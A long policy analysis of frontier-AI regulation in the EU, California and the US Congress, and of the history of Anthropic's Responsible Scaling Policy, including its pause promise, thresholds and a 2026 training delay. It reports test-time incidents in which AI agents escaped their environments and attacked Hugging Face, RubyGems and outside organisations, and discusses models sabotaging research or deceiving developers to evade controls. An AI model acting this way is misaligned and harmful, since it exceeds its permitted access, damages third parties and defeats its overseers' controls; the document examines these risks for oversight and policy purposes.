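The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a signatory can link tiers to stages of development. It sets two levels for each tracked danger. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development. Only the Critical level would therefore interfere with training. A developer can test for both levels once it has a model, but it would have to rely on a forecast to apply the Critical level before a training run.

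Signatories also have to divide responsibility inside the company. The executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development, so that the person judging the danger isn't the one who wants to launch the model. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these duties, with a checklist for companies.

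Outsiders can't easily tell whether these rules have changed a training run. The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report, but companies only have to publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information. If a company shrank a model or filtered its data because of the Code, the evidence would probably be in documents that the public can't read.

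### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the following powers.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model or have others test it |
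| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading model. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a recall, the Commission would normally hold talks in which the developer can offer commitments, and it can then make those binding.

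The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Cornelißen notes that most went to companies not already in informal contact with the Office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until the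 requests.

During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

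Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The last question is the most useful for judging whether the rules work. If the Commission publishes the answers and they are dated, they could show what each company expected before the incidents and what it changed afterwards.

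Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

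The outcome of a case could depend on the exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during testing, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

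The Commission has some good arguments that the Act applies to unreleased models. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify before training is complete would make little sense if the Act ignored models that hadn't been released. The Commission's guidelines also treat a new version of a model already on the market as the same model, so it would be easier to apply the rules to a test of that version than to a test of an entirely new model. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

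The breadth of the exemption affects planned training runs as well as escaped agents. If it is broad, a developer training a new model might have to do little more than notify the Commission until the model is ready for release. If it is narrow, the AI Office could ask during pretraining for the results from the trigger points and order the developer to reduce a risk while the model is still in training.

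## California's duties for developers: the vetoed bill of 2024 and the law of 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down before they started training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to do anything before training begins.

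### What the 2024 bill required before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if training it used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using prices at the start of training. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold. The bill would also have covered companies that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

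Training a planned model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, by the formula that the European Commission accepts. If each chip does 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, the run takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs $167 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so the model meets both tests. The 400-billion-parameter model in the EU example, at 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would not.

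Before starting the run, the developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training as well as every copy it controlled;
- put a written safety and security protocol into effect, make senior staff responsible for it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's attorney general, who could ask for the full text.

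The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model for danger, and how those tests accounted for later changes such as fine-tuning or access to new tools. It also had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. Before starting a training run, a company would therefore have had to write down what would make it stop. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lets a company approve its framework weeks after training starts.

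These duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. It did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

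A protocol is less than a full risk assessment. The developer would not have had to forecast what the planned model could do, and no agency had to approve the protocol, so a company could have submitted it and started training the same day. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm only before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and testing. The ban on models that posed an "unreasonable risk" would also have applied then. But the bill mentioned a duty of reasonable care to avoid "producing" such a model, so the attorney general could have argued that a company was careless to train one at all.

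The bill barely covered the other parts of an assessment. It had no requirements about whose data went into the model or whom the data left out, and developers didn't have to consult anyone. Unfair treatment of a group would not have counted as critical harm, however many people it affected, unless it also caused death or damage on a comparable scale.

### The veto and the replies to it

In the veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected to the size threshold, arguing that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public false confidence. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied the same strict rules to basic tasks as to critical decisions. The governor wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. An analysis by the California Assembly stresses this call for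 evidence and quotes Newsom agreeing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Before the veto, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded to OpenAI's warning that companies would leave California. In a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them. He added that it asked large developers only to do what they had already promised, to test their models for catastrophic risk. A supporters' page on an earlier version of the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, likewise argues that many developers already tested capabilities or had safety protocols.

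Newsom's point about size is partly right, since a small model trained on a large one's outputs can also be dangerous. But covering small models would have burdened the start-ups and universities that the $100 million test was designed to spare. His point about use is weaker for a rule that applies before training, because a general-purpose model has no users at that stage, and anyone who steals its weights can ignore the developer's intended use.

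### What the 2025 law kept

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. The law firm Steptoe notes that it is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems. The legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). The table compares the law with the vetoed bill, using the copy of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

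| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later training |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Any developer, but most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
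| Before training | Security, shutdown ability and written protocol | Nothing |
| Before internal use | Risk assessment and safeguards | No fixed duty; summaries of any risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months |
| Before release | Risk assessment and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | A public report, by the day of release at the latest |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
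| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, if the violation did harm or imminently threatened public safety | $1 million per violation |

For the trillion-parameter model, the vetoed bill would have allowed penalties of up to $16.7 million for a first violation and $50 million for a later one. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.6% of the cost of the model's compute.

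SB 53 keeps the written protocol, now called a "frontier AI framework", but drops the duty to be able to shut down a training run. Large developers must publish and follow the framework, which has to describe their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews risk when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, which are the earliest decisions about a model that the law mentions.

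SB 53 nevertheless applies to companies from the start of training. Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to exceed the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. Lawmakers could therefore add a duty that applies before training without redesigning the law.

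A large developer can also promise in its framework to assess risks before each large training run. The attorney general can enforce that promise, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. But the developer can drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew a promise about training.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and neither state's transparency rules add an assessment before training. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes those rules as substantially identical to California's, so the reports on particular models accompany their release. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois adds outside audits, which could examine a company's practices between releases, including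 during training. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' shared approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### SB 53's first year

The law took effect in January 2026, and companies' published frameworks vary widely. Bullock, who favours light-touch regulation, says a company can comply by covering every required topic without saying anything meaningful about any of them. xAI's framework, for example, describes its practices in brief and general terms. Its competitors typically disclose much more, but California has no realistic way to make xAI match them.

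In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law required very little, since a company may choose and change its own safety plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

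The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap, because the models responsible were experimental versions that OpenAI was still testing. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. All but one of the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and the risk of catastrophe rises materially.

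SB 1047 might have covered it, because the bill's definition of an incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, if these demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

It is much less certain whether the duties before training would have prevented the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November after an investigation that included a subpoena, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack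 over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A shutdown switch would not have helped until OpenAI knew of the attack, so monitoring would have mattered more.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. If a court accepts that the attack was foreseeable, companies could be liable for careless training and testing even without a law that specifically mentions either.

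In August, when the legislative session was almost over, OpenAI itself asked California to make SB 53 stricter by amending it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed.

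*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It finds that California still needs better arrangements for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. For now, outsiders can learn little about what happens before a release, because summaries of risks from internal use are confidential and the state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027. No public evidence shows that SB 53 has delayed or altered a training run.

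### What a company could disclose before a run

SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a company's safety protocol, but not the dates, size or expected abilities of the training run. The EU requires a notice about compute. Belfield's 2025 paper on sharing information before training goes further and discusses who should receive each piece of information.

| Information | What it is good for | Main objection | Who should get it |
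|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, compute, data and expected capability | Preparing for the model and checking the forecast | Reveals costs and launch plans to rivals | The public, if the benefit justifies the commercial cost; otherwise the government |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Showing that the company is watching for surprises | May reveal weaknesses | The public, without details that raise risk |
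| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Ruling out secret runs; estimating emissions | May help attackers | The public where safe; otherwise the government |
| Security measures | Showing where a company needs help | Helps attackers | The public learns whether security is sufficient; the government gets details |
| Testers, their resources and their time | Holding the company to its testing plan | Very little | The public |

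The clearest benefit is time to prepare. Government testers could keep staff free for the weeks when a model is due, and security agencies could help protect the data centre. Schools and job centres would have a few months' warning of a model that might affect them.

Disclosure would also make it easier to hold a company to its commitments. Suppose a company announces in March that outside testers will have six weeks with its next model, and in September gives them five days. Today, without such an announcement, the public would probably see only a line in the release documents saying that outsiders had tested the model. With the announcement, anyone could ask why the testing was cut short.

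Belfield points out that companies already have this information, so reporting it should add little paperwork. Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Rivals could use the expected end date to time their own launches, and a description of the data could reveal valuable sources or help copyright holders sue. xAI has already sued over a separate California law on disclosing training data, which it calls a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

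Telling only the government solves much of this, but then the public can't check the forecast. The company could file the full document confidentially before the training run, then publish most of it, with its original date, when it releases the model. By then the launch date is no longer secret, and the forecast is still useful as a record of what the company expected.

Security is a reason to limit the details in a notice, but not to withhold the notice altogether. Belfield argues that the largest clusters will be hard to hide because their power supply is often visible to satellites. But a government that collected a list of each company's weak points would create a new target for spies, so it should ask for no more detail than its security staff will use.

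### From notice to permission

Belfield proposed in 2024 that companies first notify the government of planned training runs. Their duties would become stricter as models became more dangerous, until they had to make a safety argument and get permission to train. Independent assessors could comment on a company's safety argument or carry out the assessment themselves.

Governments would need a way to find companies that trained models without telling anyone. Belfield suggests that the largest data centres report their usage and that auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be being used for an undeclared training run. Governments could also make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. SB 1047 would have taken a simpler approach by requiring cloud operators to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

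Requiring permission for a training run is far more demanding than requiring notice. With a notice, the government knows that a large run is under way even if the forecast in it is wrong. A regulator that grants permission has to rely on the forecast, and developers still struggle to predict individual abilities. The regulator may approve a dangerous run because the company expected a modest model, and the company can then point to the approval. A 30-day review would also cost $90 million if it left idle a cluster that costs $3 million a day.

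A sensible rule would require notice and a dated forecast for every training run above the compute threshold, and a full safety argument only when the forecast comes close to a dangerous capability. To discourage low forecasts, the regulator could require the company to pause if test results during training exceeded its forecast by a set margin. The rule would still miss small but dangerous models, a criticism Newsom made of SB 1047. Belfield concedes that the whole approach becomes less attractive if developers learn to get the same abilities from much less compute, or to spread training over many sites.

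### Federal proposals

The United States had a version of the first step for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report planned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme for testing models before release. That month, the administration also used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, after Anthropic had trained and released it.

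The most detailed proposal in Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it as a discussion draft on 4 June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock explains that it would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and regular outside audits. Federal officials could set minimum standards for the documents, which would address the problem of frameworks as thin as xAI's. Auditors could examine how a company manages risk during training, but the draft does not make clear what happens if they find the company's safeguards inadequate.

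For three years, the draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States therefore probably could not impose duties before training like those in SB 1047, and the federal rules Bullock describes contain no equivalent. Bullock supports the federal rules but thinks the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows this clause.

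Two other bills respond more directly to fears of losing control. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill in the House resembles SB 1047's shutdown duty, but supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office present it as a safety mechanism for agents that companies deploy. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Regulators would presumably have to enforce this ban before or during training, since afterwards the banned system would already exist.

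On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published its own draft bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. According to the institute's summary, the bill would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems "are used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous ones. The word "used" could cover a model that a company runs only on its own computers, but the testing would have to come after at least some of the training. As with Sanders's bill, only the ban could stop a training run before it starts, and a regulator would have to rely on a forecast of how dangerous the system would be.

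## Anthropic's promise not to train without safeguards, and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed a training run for safety reasons, although its published policy did not appear to require this.

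### How the 2023 policy worked

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach a capability level and the safeguards for it weren't ready, the company would pause development and deployment.

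Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards such capable models would need.

The first version of the policy included a safety margin so that Anthropic could pause before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the tests were supposed to show warning signs while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. For example, if a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute shows no warning signs and the margin is right, no model below 6 units should be dangerous. Anthropic would test again at 4 units, so it could train the larger model with some confidence.

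The sixfold margin was a forecast, and Anthropic found that it couldn't make one reliably. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the margin, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

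### One capability level, step by step

The March 2025 version had a level called AI R&D-4. According to Williams and Freund, a model would reach it if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The main worry was sabotage, because a model that does much of a company's research could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

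On crossing this level, Anthropic would have had to:

1. protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 security standard;
2. write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them;
3. pause if it could not do this in time.

The hard part was deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. Suppose Anthropic collects 40 assignments that it would give a new remote researcher, and the model completes 36 but fails four that require weeks of independent judgement. One manager might conclude that the model can't replace the researcher, another that it could with slightly better instructions, and a pause might depend on which manager is right.

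On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and the new version no longer contained AI R&D-4 or the duty to write an affirmative case.

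### What changed while the promise stood

The policy's clearest effect was on protection against chemical and biological weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which included access controls, classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, after-the-fact monitoring, and a rapid response to new ways around the defences. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In announcing version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers. The 2024 plan supports this claim, because it set out the safeguards before Anthropic needed them.

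These safeguards restrict who can use a trained model and make it harder to steal, but they don't affect what the model learns. Anthropic's list of the policy's successes doesn't include any training run that the policy led it to delay, shrink or redesign, and no public evidence shows that the promise had this effect.

The promise may have been useful even if it never caused a pause. A company that fears a pause has a reason to prepare its safeguards early, and if it succeeds, no pause occurs. But the record would look the same if the company had wanted the safeguards for other reasons.

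### The rules now in force

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and has amended it four times. Version 3.4, effective since 8 July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. This table summarises both columns of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

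| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
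| Sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on monitoring | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the model's own goals |

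Anthropic says it can't commit to following the right-hand column unilaterally. Its own plan for the last two rows is mostly research, monitoring and reporting, and crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause.

The policy covers only catastrophic risks. It doesn't address whose data a model learns from or whether the model will treat some groups unfairly, and Anthropic deals with its other concerns elsewhere. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons and removed a reference to cyber operations, without explaining either change.

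Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the dangers, test results and safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers all publicly deployed models and any model used internally that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve the report. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to risks that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

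The reports' due dates depend on the calendar and on when models are used, so no report is due when a training run starts. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 August and starts pretraining a new model on 10 August. It begins using the model internally on 20 December and decides on 5 January that the model poses significantly greater risks. It then has until 4 February to publish an analysis, almost six months after training began. The August report might discuss future models, but a report on existing models is a weak basis for judging the next one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up.

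### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy contains two commitments to delay development if necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument about its own risk. Anthropic must then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

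Neither commitment applies in a close race with one reckless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. For example, four companies might be close to automating their research, three with excellent safeguards and one with almost none. The first commitment wouldn't apply because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead, and the second wouldn't apply because of the careless company. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.1 made clear that it is free to do so.

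### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument depends on how much more risk the other companies create when one pauses. As an invented example, suppose three companies each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 6. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 4. If its customers and researchers move to the other two, and these grow faster and less careful until each adds 3.5 points, the total rises to 7. The pause raises the total risk only if the other two add more than 3 points each on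 average.

Nobody has measured this effect. In the policy, Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The effect could also go the other way, because a leading company that keeps training gives its competitors a reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but argues that a leader can also pull others towards better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that better practices don't justify the acceleration if even the best ones are inadequate.

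Anthropic gives two further reasons. Tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. A company acting alone may also be unable to meet the highest standards. The research organisation RAND judged that its top level of security against theft was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

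### Whether a movable threshold binds anyone

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let its promise appear firmer than it was. Critics can point out that a threshold does not constrain models that come close to it if the company may rewrite it as they approach. The policy's changelog contains some evidence for their view.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
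| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own led to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause disappeared, as did the duty to write an affirmative case at AI R&D-4 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The AI research threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI made it much faster than it would otherwise be |

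The second change came in the same month that Anthropic activated the standard, and the third came two weeks after it struggled to rule out AI R&D-4. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic's reasons are worth considering. In May 2025 it argued that weapons misuse would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. Not every revision loosened the rules, since version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

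Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, replies in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. This is true. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second also allowed this if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the reply defends Anthropic's honesty better than it defends the threshold, because it confirms that the promise was conditional from the start. The policy included the promise in its description of itself but put the condition in a footnote.

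Williams and Freund make a better case for the change. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, partly because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. The old policy created a similar temptation, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to enormous costs or a pause.

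They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause. They also worry that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it deploys very capable models.

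Anthropic could also make its thresholds harder to change while keeping the right to revise them. The board currently approves changes in consultation with the trust, and they can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes them. Anthropic could apply any change that weakens a threshold only to training runs starting at least six months later, so that it couldn't relax a rule for a model it was about to train. California's law wouldn't necessarily help, because Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties.

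### Crossing the new threshold

Under version 3.4, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In the policy's example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

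By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was so close to this line that the measurements couldn't show whether it had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's August assessment put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In the policy's example, that would be a yearly gain of 9<sup>1.97</sup>, or about 76, instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

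On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic was therefore applying the threshold to models it may not yet have trained, which is unusual. It hasn't published the forecasts behind the decision, so outsiders can't check them.

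The admission is evidence against the claim that Anthropic would always move the threshold before reaching it. It is also consistent with Williams and Freund's point about incentives, because by then crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause.

Anthropic finished some of the work it had planned for this threshold before declaring the threshold met. In February it had set a goal of becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October, about three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance.

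### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and stronger security for the model's weights than it had at the time, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

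Anthropic compared its safeguards with the standard it wanted for a planned model, found them lacking and postponed the training run. This is closer to a decision based on a pre-training risk assessment than anything the company is known to have done under the old promise. Amodei's explanation doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two commitments in the policy's appendix probably didn't apply. He describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that none of them has a clear lead.

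Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun and has not published the assessment, the standard or the original start date. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the chips for later training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could settle the question by confirming when the run was due to start and what was missing.

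If the nearest competitor is three months behind, actually delaying training by six weeks would use up half the lead. Investors didn't seem worried, though, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Lotz reports other precautions in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), including a trial rule that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

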